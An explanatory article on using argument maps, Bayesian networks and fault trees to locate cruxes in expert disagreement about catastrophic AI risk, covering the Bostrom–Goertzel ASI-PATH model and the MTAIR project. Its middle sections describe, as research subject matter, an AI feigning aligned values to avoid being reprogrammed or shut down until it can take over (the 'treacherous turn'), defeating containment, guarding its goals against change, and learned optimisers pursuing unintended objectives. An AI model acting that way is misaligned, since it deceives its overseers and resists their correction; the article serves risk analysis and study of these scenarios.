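# Bayesian Network and Argument-Map Models of Expert Disagreement about Transformative AI

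## How a disagreement can be written as a network of probabilities

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Experts disagree about when it will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Some put the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe this century well below 1 per cent, while others put it at 20 per cent or more. Surveys record these estimates but little of the reasoning behind them. Two people may both answer "20 per cent" for quite different reasons, and a large gap between two answers may come from disagreement about a single question.

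Since about 2016, several groups of researchers have broken arguments about advanced AI into separate claims, linked the claims in a diagram, usually attached probabilities, and looked for the claims on which experts disagree. People in this field call such a claim a crux if changing one's mind about it would considerably change one's conclusion. The approach is still unusual. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, notes that work on catastrophic AI risk typically handles uncertainty through narrative or several alternative scenarios, and seldom uses explicit probabilities.

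The diagrams themselves are older than the debate about AI, and they differ in what they can express.

### Argument maps

An argument map is a diagram of claims joined by "supports" and "opposes" links, usually without probabilities. The main contention is at the top, with reasons and objections beneath it and objections to those objections further down. A reason often consists of several premises that support the claim only in combination, and authors tend to leave one unstated. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on turning texts about AI risk into formal models, describes the mapper's task as finding the claims, the inferential links between them, the unstated assumptions, and the places where the author expresses doubt or confidence.

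Suppose someone argues that software progress will be fast, so transformative AI will arrive before 2040. The mapper draws a supporting link between the two claims and adds the missing premise, perhaps that better software is enough without much more hardware. A critic can then object to either the software forecast or the hardware premise, and everyone can see which one the critic disputes.

An argument map doesn't show how strong each link is, so a reader can't get a degree of belief by counting three supporting links and two opposing ones. Two reasons that rest on the same fact also look independent. Two people can agree on every link in the map while one thinks the conclusion is nearly certain and the other thinks it is a remote possibility.

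### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network replaces the argument map's support and opposition with conditional probabilities. Each node is one claim or quantity, such as "alignment methods are not ready in time" (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). An arrow from a parent node to a child node means that the child's probability may depend on the parent's state. The arrows cannot form a loop. Each node with parents has a conditional probability table, which lists its probabilities for every combination of its parents' states. A node without parents needs only a plain probability.

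An arrow need not stand for a cause. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) explains that modellers often draw arrows in the causal direction, especially when they want to study interventions. But in MTAIR, a project that maps the debate about AI risk, an arrow means only that information about one node affects the estimate for another.

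The tables together fix the probability of every complete state of affairs, that is, of every way of settling all the claims at once:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

The probability of a complete state, in which every claim is marked true or false, is the product of each node's probability given the states of its parents. Statisticians call this the factorisation of the joint distribution. The probability of a single claim is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete states in which that claim is true.

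The factorisation greatly reduces the number of probabilities a person has to specify. Ten yes/no claims can combine in 1,024 ways, so describing beliefs about them without any structure takes 1,023 separate numbers. If no claim has more than two parents, 40 numbers are enough. The reduction comes entirely from the arrows that the modeller leaves out. Leaving one out is a substantive assumption that two claims have no further bearing on each other once certain other claims are settled.

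A node with many parents still needs many probabilities. If a yes/no node has k yes/no parents, there are 2ᵏ combinations of parent states, and someone must supply the probability of "yes" for each (the probability of "no" follows by subtraction). Two parents require 4 numbers, five require 32 and ten require 1,024. Ten parents are not uncommon in practice, according to *User Interface Tools for Navigation in Conditional Probability Tables* (2013). For nodes with more than two states, Drury and colleagues give the general rule: multiply together the numbers of states of all the parents, then multiply by the child's number of states minus one. This matters for timelines, since "before 2040, yes or no" is a crude way to represent a forecast. If a timeline node has four states (before 2030, the 2030s, the 2040s, later), a yes/no child with that parent and two yes/no parents needs 16 numbers.

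In medicine such numbers can come from patient records. There are no records of past transitions to transformative AI, so the numbers have to come from elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or model structure from experts. Environmental risk models often rely on expert judgement too. Drury and colleagues cite a review in which 18 of 69 networks took their numbers from expert judgement with no learning from data, and another 41 combined the two. However, the standard elicitation procedures are meant to end with one number per entry, while finding the source of a disagreement requires keeping the experts' numbers separate. In the Sheffield framework, a facilitator guides a group towards consensus. In the IDEA protocol, experts estimate privately, discuss, and revise privately, and then the organisers combine their answers mathematically.

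### A worked example

A toy model can use three claims: software progress is fast (F), transformative AI arrives before 2040 (T), and alignment methods are not ready (M). In this model, a catastrophe happens if and only if T and M are both true. Arrows run from F to T and M, and from T and M to the catastrophe. No arrow connects T and M, so they are independent once we know whether F is true.

Expert 1 gives five numbers: P(F) = 0.5, P(T | F) = 0.9, P(T | not F) = 0.3, P(M | F) = 0.6 and P(M | not F) = 0.2. The vertical bar means "given". A catastrophe can come about with fast software progress or without it:

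- with F: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.27
- without F: 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03

The total is 0.30.

Now suppose that a survey had asked Expert 1 only for overall probabilities. The answers would be P(T) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 and P(M) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. A reader who multiplied them to estimate the probability of both would get 0.24, which is a fifth too low because T and M share a cause. If transformative AI arrives before 2040, fast software progress was probably behind it, so the probability of F rises from 0.5 to 0.75, which raises the probability of M from 0.4 to 0.5. The correct product is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, as before.

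Anyone who forecasts a date by multiplying the probabilities of a series of requirements can make the same mistake. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses this method and warns that people who do so may use unconditional probabilities where conditional ones belong. It assumes that a world on track for transformative AI has a higher risk of disruption by war, and a lower risk of disruption by natural pandemics, than the unconditional estimates would give. Joseph Carlsmith's well-known argument about power-seeking AI is also a chain of conditional premises. Such a chain is a network that needs very few numbers, because each premise needs a probability only for the case in which all the earlier premises are true, but it contains nothing about the other cases.

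### Fault trees and influence diagrams

Before Bayesian networks existed, engineers had a simpler tool, the fault tree. It derives one failure, called the top event, from simpler events through AND and OR gates. The event above an AND gate occurs if all the events beneath it occur, and the event above an OR gate occurs if at least one does. The method dates from a 1961 study of a missile launch control system, according to *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025). *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) applies it to AI that is significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In its tree, a catastrophe requires both that such an AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity and that its actions are unsafe, and each of these requires three further conditions. Barrett and Baum put no probabilities in the tree because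 they judged many of the quantities too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

When analysts do add probabilities, an OR gate with independent inputs a and b gives 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), and an AND gate gives a × b. Jahanian gives the general rule for an AND gate as the probability of one event times the probability of the other given the first, which equals a × b only if the events are independent. Ordinary fault trees assume that all their basic events are independent, which Portinale and Bobbio (2013), in *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis*, call the major weak point of the method. Someone who entered T and M as basic events under an AND gate would get the wrong answer from the survey, 0.24.

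*Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials* (2023) recommends handling this within the fault tree by adding the common cause as an event shared by both branches. In the example, this gives the right numbers if T can occur either for reasons unconnected with software (probability 0.3) or through F together with a further event whose probability is 0.857. But the further event corresponds to nothing an expert has ever thought about, so nobody could be asked for its probability.

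Portinale and Bobbio show that every fault tree can be converted into a Bayesian network, with its gates becoming tables of zeros and ones. Unlike the tree, the network can also include gates that work only most of the time and nodes with more than two states. It also makes it easy to reason backwards from a failure to its causes. In their example, an industrial controller, the input units are somewhat more likely to fail than the output units (0.106 against 0.093). But if the whole controller has failed, the input units are less likely than the output units to have failed (0.172 against 0.204), because the input side has more backup. For disputes about AI, a fault tree suits an argument of the form "all of these things would have to go wrong", and is far easier to read than a set of tables. It is poorly suited to disputes about how strongly one claim bears on another.

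An influence diagram extends a Bayesian network by adding decisions and the values placed on outcomes. By convention, as in *Solving decision problems with endogenous uncertainty and conditional information revelation* (2023), squares stand for decisions, circles for uncertain events and diamonds for values. In the example, one could add a square for "governments double spending on alignment research", with an arrow to M, and a diamond that scores each outcome and its cost. Two people who agree on every probability can still choose differently because they value the outcomes differently, and a plain Bayesian network cannot represent that disagreement. Some projects use only part of the notation, such as MTAIR, whose diagrams mainly map uncertain claims.

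### Comparing two experts

Suppose Expert 2 uses the same graph and probabilities as Expert 1, except that Expert 2 thinks fast software progress is unlikely and sets P(F) = 0.2.

| Quantity | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast software progress (F) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| T if F is true | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| T if F is false | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| M if F is true | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| M if F is false | 0.20 | 0.20 |
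| T overall | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| M overall | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Catastrophe | 0.30 | 0.156 |

In a survey, the two experts would give different answers about timelines, alignment and catastrophe. All of these differences come from a single disagreement further up the graph, about whether software progress will be fast. If they learned whether it will be, they would agree about everything else, so debating alignment methods would waste their time.

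Replacing one expert's number at a node with the other's, called a node swap, shows how much that node contributes to the disagreement. Using Expert 2's figure for F in Expert 1's network lowers the probability of catastrophe from 0.30 to 0.156, which is the whole difference between the two experts. Swapping the table for T or for M does not change the probability.

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) formalized this in *Why did the distribution change?* to explain why a quantity, such as a retailer's average inventory, had changed between two periods. They keep the graph fixed, replace the old table with the new one at one node at a time, and record how the quantity changes after each replacement. The arithmetic is the same if the two sets of tables belong to two people.

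They also identified a complication that arises when the experts differ at more than one node. Suppose Expert 3 shares Expert 2's low figure for F and also puts P(M | F) at 0.3 instead of 0.6. Expert 3's probability of catastrophe is then 0.102, which is 0.198 below Expert 1's. If we change Expert 1's figures to Expert 3's one at a time, starting with F, then F accounts for 0.144 of the gap and M for 0.054. Starting with M instead attributes 0.135 to M and 0.063 to F, so the order determines which node appears to be the main source of the dispute. Budhathoki and colleagues deal with this by averaging over all possible orders. This average, known in game theory as the Shapley value, assigns 0.1035 to F and 0.0945 to M. Averaging avoids an arbitrary choice of order, but when the orders give such different answers, the finding should be that the two nodes matter jointly.

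Differences can also cancel out. An expert who sets P(F) = 0.2 and P(M | not F) = 0.8, but otherwise shares Expert 1's numbers, arrives at exactly 0.30. A survey about catastrophe alone would show these two in agreement.

### Sensitivity is not disagreement

Sensitivity analysis, which is easy to confuse with node swaps, measures how much the conclusion changes when one input changes a little. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, define an input's sensitivity value as how steeply the conclusion's probability changes with that input at the input's current value. For Expert 1, the sensitivity value of P(F) is 0.48, so raising P(F) by one percentage point raises the probability of catastrophe by 0.48 percentage points. The sensitivity value of P(M | F) is 0.45.

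Yet P(M | F) contributes nothing to the dispute between Experts 1 and 2, because both put it at 0.6. However sensitive the result is to an input, that input moves two experts apart only to the extent that they give it different values. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) proves that the Shapley method likewise assigns a share of exactly zero to a node whose probabilities are the same on both sides. Conversely, an input with low sensitivity can matter if experts differ widely on it. P(T | not F) has a sensitivity value of only 0.10, but if one expert set it at 0.05 and another at 0.95, that alone would put them nine percentage points apart.

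High sensitivity is a good reason to study a question, since a shared mistake about it would skew both experts' conclusions, but it isn't evidence that the experts disagree about it.

Changing one input at a time can understate the effect of changing several together. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli give a small network with two medical tests and a disease, in which the probabilities of a positive result on each test have sensitivity values of only 0.015 and 0.060, but raising both together sharply increases the probability of disease. They propose varying all the inputs at once, each over a range, and calculating how much of the resulting variation each one produces. If the range at each node is the spread of expert opinion, the calculation takes account of disagreement as well as sensitivity. Such a range is an instance of meta-uncertainty, a probability distribution over the probability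 itself, which can represent either the spread of opinion or one person's doubt about their own estimate. These two uses need to be kept separate, because experts who all say "about 0.5, but I really don't know" are very uncertain but do not disagree.

### Parameter and structural disagreement

Experts 1 and 2 accept the same graph but put different numbers in it, which is a parameter disagreement. In a structural disagreement, people disagree about the nodes, definitions or links. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes both the structure of catastrophe scenarios and the values of their key parameters as contested.

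Two experts can give the same probabilities and still disagree about the structure of the network. An expert might give the same five probabilities as Expert 1 but think that an early arrival of transformative AI would itself leave alignment researchers short of time. This expert would want an arrow from T to M. The table for M would then need four numbers, such as 0.65 if F and T are both true, 0.15 if only F is, 0.41 if only T is, and 0.11 if neither is. Averaged over T, these give P(M | F) = 0.6 and P(M | not F) = 0.2, as Expert 1 said, but the probability of catastrophe is now 0.354 instead of 0.30. Comparing the original five numbers would not reveal the disagreement, and the experts' tables for M can't be swapped because one has two rows and the other has four. The method of Budhathoki and colleagues also assumes that the graph stays the same.

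Sometimes a graph that includes the disputed arrow can represent both views. The expert who rejects the arrow enters the same probability for M whether or not T is true. This turns the structural disagreement into a parameter disagreement, but it requires a longer table. It helps much less when experts disagree about definitions. If one expert takes "transformative AI" to mean a surge in economic growth and another takes it to mean a system that passes certain tests, their probabilities for T refer to different events, and comparing them is pointless until the node is split in two. Adding the disputed arrow also doesn't help when an expert believes in a route to catastrophe that nobody has drawn, such as deliberate misuse of well-aligned AI.

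### When a model has located a disagreement

A node swap is arithmetic on whatever numbers someone enters. If two sets of inputs give different results, it will always attribute the difference to some node, so the attribution alone doesn't show that the model has located a disagreement between actual people.

The experts have to supply the numbers themselves. If a modeller fills in the tables from two experts' essays, a swap compares two of the modeller's interpretations. This limitation is especially serious for conditional probabilities such as P(M | not F), because few writers state them and the modeller has to guess.

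Both experts also have to accept the structure, including the definitions and the missing arrows. One inexpensive precaution is to ask each of them for the probability of the conclusion directly and compare it with what the network yields from their other answers. The expert who wanted an arrow from T to M would say 0.354 where Expert 1's graph gives 0.30, and the mismatch would be a sign that something in the graph is wrong for that person. (It could also mean that the person's beliefs do not quite fit together, which is common, and only a conversation will tell which.)

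Finally, the model has to be checked against something outside it. The network of Experts 1 and 2 implies that if new evidence led Expert 2 to think fast software progress as likely as not, Expert 2's probability of catastrophe should rise from 0.156 to about 0.30. Researchers can test this by showing experts such evidence, or waiting for the question to resolve, and then asking them again. If Expert 2 accepts the new figure for F, sees no reason to change any other number, and still puts the chance of catastrophe near 0.156, then F was not what divided the two, even if swapping their values for F in the model suggested it was.

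## Bostrom against Goertzel: a fault tree of one dispute (2017)

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that AI far more capable than humans could threaten human survival. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who works on the open-source project OpenCog, published two articles disputing core parts of the argument. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy quantified this dispute in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (2017). Analysts of other risks had often treated expert disagreement as different inputs to one model, but Baum and his colleagues knew of no one who had done so for superintelligence.

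### The ASI-PATH tree

Their model, ASI-PATH, is the fault tree that Barrett and Baum had published earlier without probabilities. It covers a single scenario. People build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. In the "takeoff" that follows, each version produces a more intelligent one, until a superintelligence gains a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for enough superiority to dominate the world completely. A catastrophe then requires six conditions, each with its own probability:

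- P1: superintelligence through such a takeoff is possible.
- P2: people create a seed AI and it improves itself.
- P3: containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- P4: humans fail to make the AI's goals safe.
- P5: the AI does not make its own goals safe.
- P6: nobody deters the AI from acting unsafely.

AND gates join all six, so the probability of catastrophe is their product.

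Barrett and Baum's original tree has further layers. A seed AI might have a novel design or emulate a whole human brain, which would mean scanning a brain, digitizing the scan and simulating the result. Containment might work by limiting the takeoff or by restraining the superintelligence afterwards. Designers might try to make the AI's goals safe by seeking a mathematical proof before launch, or by shaping the goals with reward and punishment during takeoff, as Goertzel and a colleague had suggested. Either approach could fail if nobody tries it, the theory or implementation is wrong, or an adversary interferes. Barrett and Baum also drew the goal-safety branch a second way and labelled two of its gates "AND/OR?" because they did not know which belonged there. The 2017 paper represents this whole branch with a single number, P4.

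### What the two men disagree about

The dispute over containment is about whether people could tell that an AI has bad values while it is still weak. In Bostrom's "treacherous turn", the AI's tasks are at first so simple that its values make no difference. Later it works out that its values differ from what people want, and that they would reprogram it or shut it down if they knew. It therefore pretends to share their values until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel doubts that the AI could keep up this pretense, because it would have to maintain an increasingly complicated set of lies in front of people who are smarter than it is and in control. He thinks it would more probably misbehave before it had learned what people object to and how to hide it, which Baum and colleagues call the "sordid stumble". If Goertzel is right, people will find faulty AIs early, when they are easiest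 to contain, and P3 is lower.

One part of the dispute is whether humans can give an AI safe goals. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, and that an AI that only wants to count grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values. Baum and colleagues sum up his side as the "difficulty thesis", which holds that even with strong precautions and careful engineering, we may fail to get AIs to care about human values in the right way. They assign Goertzel the "weak difficulty thesis", which holds only that human values are harder to learn than most other concepts. Both labels come from *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (Sotala 2015). Sotala had once defended the difficulty thesis but now defended only the weak version, partly because algorithms trained on simple language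 tasks were picking up much of the complexity of human concepts as a by-product.

Baum and colleagues add their own argument that good values may be easier for an AI to acquire than the ability to take over the world, because almost all humans have acceptable values and almost none could take over the world. They concede that AI cognition may be too different from human cognition for the comparison to hold.

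If humans fail, the AI might still acquire safe goals by itself. Bostrom thinks this unlikely because of what he calls goal-content integrity: an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to protect them from change. He allows exceptions, such as when an agent adopts a new goal so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. Goertzel suspects instead that nearly all superintelligent minds will converge on one abstract value system, centred on values such as joy, growth and choice. An AI with bad goals could then drift towards acceptable ones, although he warns that these universal values might also be compatible with value systems people today would find abhorrent.

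### The numbers

Baum and colleagues set P1, P2 and P6 to 1 and estimated the other three probabilities from each man's arguments. They then weighted the two positions at each node by how plausible they found each one.

| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3: containment fails | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| P4: humans fail to give safe goals | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
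| P5: AI fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.905 |
| Catastrophe | 0.51 | 0.10 | | | 0.25 |

They favoured Goertzel on P3 and P4 because they judged that the AIs of 2017 could already learn complex tasks such as face recognition but were nowhere near able to outwit people with elaborate lies. They favoured Bostrom on P5 because they thought an agent's values come mainly from its design and environment, and saw no reason for all AIs to converge on the same values. Equal weights at every node give almost the same total, about 0.26, because leaning towards Goertzel on two nodes and towards Bostrom on the third roughly cancels out.

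Averaging the two men's conclusions, instead of weighting each node, would give 0.31. That average assumes that one man is right about everything. Weighting each node also allows for mixed positions, such as Goertzel being right about deception and Bostrom about the stability of goals, and it treats being right on one point as no evidence about the others. Both methods assume that one of the two men is right on each point. The authors acknowledge that both could be wrong, and that allowing for other positions could move the total almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

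They also say that they made the estimates with little effort, that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and that different AIs built under different conditions would have different risks. They observe that 0.51 and 0.10 are both extremely high, so Bostrom and Goertzel seem to agree that the risk is major. But that agreement depends on the factors set to 1. If both men put P2 at 0.1 instead of 1, their totals would be 0.05 and 0.01.

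### Where the fivefold gap comes from

The authors considered the details of their analysis more valuable than the totals, but they did not work out how much each node contributes to the gap. Their figures are enough to do it. Because the model is a product, the ratio between the two conclusions is the product of the ratios at the nodes:

0.513 / 0.10 = (0.6 / 0.5) × (0.9 / 0.4) × (0.95 / 0.5) = 1.2 × 2.25 × 1.9 = 5.13

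Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum: 0.182 + 0.811 + 0.642 = 1.635. Each node's share of the disagreement is its logarithm divided by the total. The table also shows the node swaps in both directions.

| Node | Ratio | Share of the gap | Goertzel's 0.10 with Bostrom's number | Bostrom's 0.51 with Goertzel's number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | 1.20 | 11% | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| P4 | 2.25 | 50% | 0.225 | 0.23 |
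| P5 | 1.90 | 39% | 0.19 | 0.27 |

The logarithmic shares do not depend on the order of the swaps, and any factor on which the two men agree has a share of zero. Order does matter when the gap is measured in percentage points, since swapping P4 alone adds 12.5 points to Goertzel's total but subtracts 28.5 from Bostrom's. The Shapley method assigns 49 per cent of the gap to P4, 39 per cent to P5 and 12 per cent to P3, which is close to the logarithmic shares.

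On these figures, the dispute is mainly about goals, above all whether humans can give an AI safe ones, and the treacherous turn matters little. However, P3's small share depends on the levels assigned to the two men, 0.6 and 0.5, which the authors picked for simplicity and did not argue for. They proposed a difference of 0.1 because detecting bad values is only one part of containment, and they left aside anything else about containment on which the men might differ. They said that other levels were possible. With 0.2 and 0.1, the difference would be the same but the ratio would rise from 1.2 to 2, and P3 would account for 32 per cent of the gap, P4 for 38 and P5 for 30.

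### How well the numbers fit the two men

Baum and colleagues tried to represent Bostrom and Goertzel faithfully, but neither man supplied the numbers. In the acknowledgements, they thank Goertzel for comments on a draft, without saying whether he accepted the figures, and do not mention Bostrom. The paper includes no reply from either man.

Goertzel had rejected this sort of quantification two years earlier. *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, discusses the claim that AIs with many different final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as protecting their goals from change. Goertzel objected that nobody knew enough to estimate even roughly how many AIs would do so. Yet the 0.95 for Bostrom's P5 depends on such a judgement. Goertzel was also more cautious about the treacherous turn than the "sordid stumble" suggests. He wrote that nobody could rule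 it out but that there was no reason to think it especially likely, and proposed studying it in experiments on AIs below human level.

On P4, the weak difficulty thesis understates Goertzel's optimism. In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016), he defends the "value learning thesis", which holds that an AI taught human values consistently and interactively as it approaches human-level intelligence will probably adopt them in earnest. Sotala had described this thesis as basically the opposite of one of the ideas that would support the weak difficulty thesis. If the teaching conditions were met, Goertzel's P4 might be nearer 0.1 than 0.4. With P4 at 0.1, his total would be 0.025, the gap would be twentyfold, and P4 would account for 73 per cent of it.

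The figure for P5 has a weaker basis. In an essay version of the 2016 article, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Goertzel mentions universal values in passing and says that his two main theses do not depend on them. The P5 estimate based on this passing mention accounts for 39 per cent of the modelled disagreement. If Goertzel's P5 were also 0.95, his total would be 0.19, the gap would shrink to 2.7-fold, and P4 would explain 82 per cent of it.

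The same essay suggests that P3 and P4 are not independent for Goertzel. He introduces the web of lies mainly to explain why an AI would learn human values sincerely. Having the values, he argues, is easier than faking them for a system with limited computing resources. A person who came to doubt this would have to raise both P3 and P4. Takeoff speed also links them, since a fast takeoff leaves little time to contain the AI or train its goals.

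### Disagreements outside the tree

The tree leaves out some of what divides the two men. Goertzel lists six claims that he attributes to Bostrom and like-minded writers, and tends to agree with the first four, including that an AI free to modify itself will probably lose the human-friendly goals it started with. But the AND gate in ASI-PATH means that an AI given safe goals by humans cannot cause a catastrophe. Baum and colleagues noticed that convergence on universal values could pull an AI away from good goals as well as towards them, but their formula includes only movement towards good goals. Suppose that convergence were complete, so that starting goals made no difference, and that the universal values were unsafe half the time, as Goertzel's 0.5 for P5 suggests. The chance of unsafe goals would then be 0.5 instead of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and Goertzel's total would rise from 0.10 to 0.25.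 Barrett and Baum's earlier model partly addresses this by including goal stability among the things an AI's designers must achieve, so that drift counts towards P4.

Goertzel singles out one claim on his list as the real point of disagreement, that a superintelligence with values unlike ours would quite likely wipe out humanity. He suggests that such an AI might go elsewhere and leave people alone. The tree could represent this outcome only by counting the AI's goals as safe, even though neither human teaching nor convergence had made them safe. But elsewhere in the review, Goertzel describes the core issue as whether the AIs that humans build and teach will be indifferent to people, which is close to P4. His own account therefore only partly supports the finding about P4.

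Other critics reject the single scenario. Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, argues that an AI could cause a catastrophe without being able to dominate the world, and that several routes could each lead to disaster. If Bostrom and Goertzel both accepted an additional, independent route with a probability of 0.2, their totals would become 0.61 and 0.28. The ratio between them would fall from 5.1 to 2.2 without either man changing any of his estimates in the original tree.

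### Timelines

The model cannot represent a disagreement about timelines, because P2 has no date and Baum and colleagues gave it the same value for both men. They thought the true value was well below 1, which is one reason they considered 0.25 an overestimate. Leaving out timelines may matter little for this pair. In the 2015 review, Goertzel expected human-level AI in one to two decades, compared with three to four in the expert surveys that Bostrom cited, and called the difference minor. Like Bostrom, he expected superintelligence to follow within years. He was less worried than Bostrom even though he expected human-level AI sooner than most of the surveyed experts.

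Extending the tree to people who disagree about dates would mean changing P3 and P4 as well as P2. Barrett and Baum point out that an earlier seed AI might take off more slowly and so be easier to contain, but that there would be less time to work out how to make its goals safe. An earlier date would therefore tend to lower P3 and raise P4. Two experts who agreed on how P3 and P4 depend on the date could still reach different totals because they expected different dates.

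## The MTAIR project's map of the debate (2019 to 2022)

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project tried to map the whole debate about catastrophic risk from advanced AI, including when such AI will arrive, by which technical route, and what research might make it safe. Baum and colleagues had modelled one scenario and two thinkers, in a tree without dates. MTAIR's members planned to add experts' probabilities once their map was ready, but by 2022 they had published the map without them.

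### From a diagram to a project

MTAIR grew out of a diagram that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published in *Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment* (2019). They drew disputed hypotheses as boxes and linked them to the scenarios and research approaches that each one favours or disfavours. Their notes cover fifteen hypotheses, phrased as questions, including whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will behave like a single agent pursuing goals, whether today's machine learning can scale up to AGI, and whether capabilities will jump just before or just after that point. The arrows are labelled "yes", "no" or "defer", the last for people who think a question is still too unclear to answer.

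Cottier and Shah left out premises that most people in AI safety accept, such as Bostrom's claim that high intelligence can go with almost any goal. They also warned that their arrows stand for loose evidential relations, not logical implications. None of the fifteen questions is about when AGI will arrive. One reader pointed out other gaps, including deliberate misuse of AI and whether AI developers will be careful by default. The reply accepted that developers' carefulness was a crux and mentioned that other people were already working on larger models of the same kind.

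MTAIR, which became such a model, began at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory under the title "AI Forecasting: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?" The laboratory funded the project for one year, while outside members volunteered. The Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism grant-maker, then funded most of the outside members. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute paid for Daniel Eth's time, and the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy gave Aryeh Englander a grant. Eth, Englander and David Manheim led the project, and at least seventeen people, including Cottier, worked on it at some point. Shah commented on drafts.

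The team presented its work in eight posts, starting on 28 July 2021, which Manheim collected as *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Manheim, 2021). Seven of the members published a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), in June 2022. The team based the model's structure mainly on published arguments and its own understanding of them, with comments from outside researchers.

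The members drew their diagrams in Analytica, a commercial program for building quantitative decision models. According to *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, a case study on the vendor's website, they drew influence diagrams in the first phase and planned to add probability distributions in the second. With an ordinary drawing program, they would have had to rebuild everything to add the distributions. However, Analytica's free edition lets anyone run a model of any size and change its inputs, but not create more than 100 objects. An outside critic could therefore enter different numbers in the full model but needed an expensive licence to add a missing argument, which made disagreements about parameters much easier to express than disagreements about structure.

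### How to read the model

A variable node, usually an oval or a rounded rectangle with a thin outline, represents one claim or quantity, such as the growth rate of computing power per dollar. A rounded rectangle with a bold outline is a module, which contains a smaller diagram. Some nodes matter in several modules, so the team placed copies of them there. Analytica calls these copies alias nodes and prints their names in italics. Small squares mark AND, OR and NOT, like the gates of a fault tree. The software can also combine nodes in many other ways, which the diagrams do not show.

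The network has no loops, although a few diagrams seem to contain one. Analytica draws a two-headed arrow between two modules when one of them holds an alias from the other, even if influence runs in only one direction.

MTAIR's arrows show only which claim informs another, so some of them run from effect to cause. In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (Martin and Eth, 2021), for example, an arrow runs from the expected date of human-level AI to the number of breakthroughs still needed to build it. The missing breakthroughs determine the date, but someone who already has good reason to expect an early date should conclude that few breakthroughs remain.

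This is legitimate in a Bayesian network, but it can mislead anyone who uses the model to choose a policy. Suppose a treaty delayed human-level AI by ten years. Entering the later date would raise the estimated number of missing breakthroughs and so lower the estimated chance of a sudden jump in capabilities, even though a treaty doesn't change how many breakthroughs the technology requires. The team hoped the model would eventually inform decisions, which would require redrawing links like this.

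The ban on loops particularly limits how the model handles timelines. The model has nodes for early AI speeding up research on hardware or algorithms, but no loop in which better AI enlarges the economy, the larger economy funds bigger AI projects, and those projects produce better AI. The team acknowledged this gap.

### From inputs to failure modes

The model forecasts high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that, individually or collectively, can perform almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans perform, or can learn them quickly. The team avoided "AGI" and "transformative AI" because many people think these terms assume answers to disputed questions. It treated HLMI as a precursor to, and likely cause of, transformative AI.

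The inputs on the left of the top-level diagram are progress in hardware and neuroscience, the technical requirements for HLMI, a possible race to build it, and arguments by analogy about the nature of intelligence. The model uses them to estimate when HLMI will arrive and what kind it will be. Later parts of the diagram use both estimates, because the date determines how long safety researchers have to work and the kind of HLMI determines which of their methods could apply.

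The middle of the diagram covers takeoff, the transition from HLMI to far more capable AI, and the problem of learned optimisation. Training may produce a system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, which may not be the one its designers wanted. *Modeling Risks from Learned Optimization* (Cottier, 2021) gives the example of a program trained only on mazes in which every door, including the exit, is red. It may learn to search very efficiently for red doors instead of exits. In Cottier's module, this failure requires that HLMI contains such an optimiser, that its objective matches the intended one only in training, that the mismatch is too dangerous to correct later, and that nobody stops the deployment. The probability of each condition is conditional on the earlier ones.

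The module mostly follows one influential paper on the subject. Cottier considered responses and alternative perspectives but did not model them explicitly. A critic who rejects the paper's framing can therefore only assign a low probability to one of its steps, which makes a structural disagreement look like a disagreement about that step's probability.

Safety research appears along the top of the diagram. It can help by aligning HLMI before it arrives or by keeping it correctable so that people can fix problems as they appear. The team was still working out the ways in which many of the research programmes were supposed to succeed, and called its treatment of them approximate.

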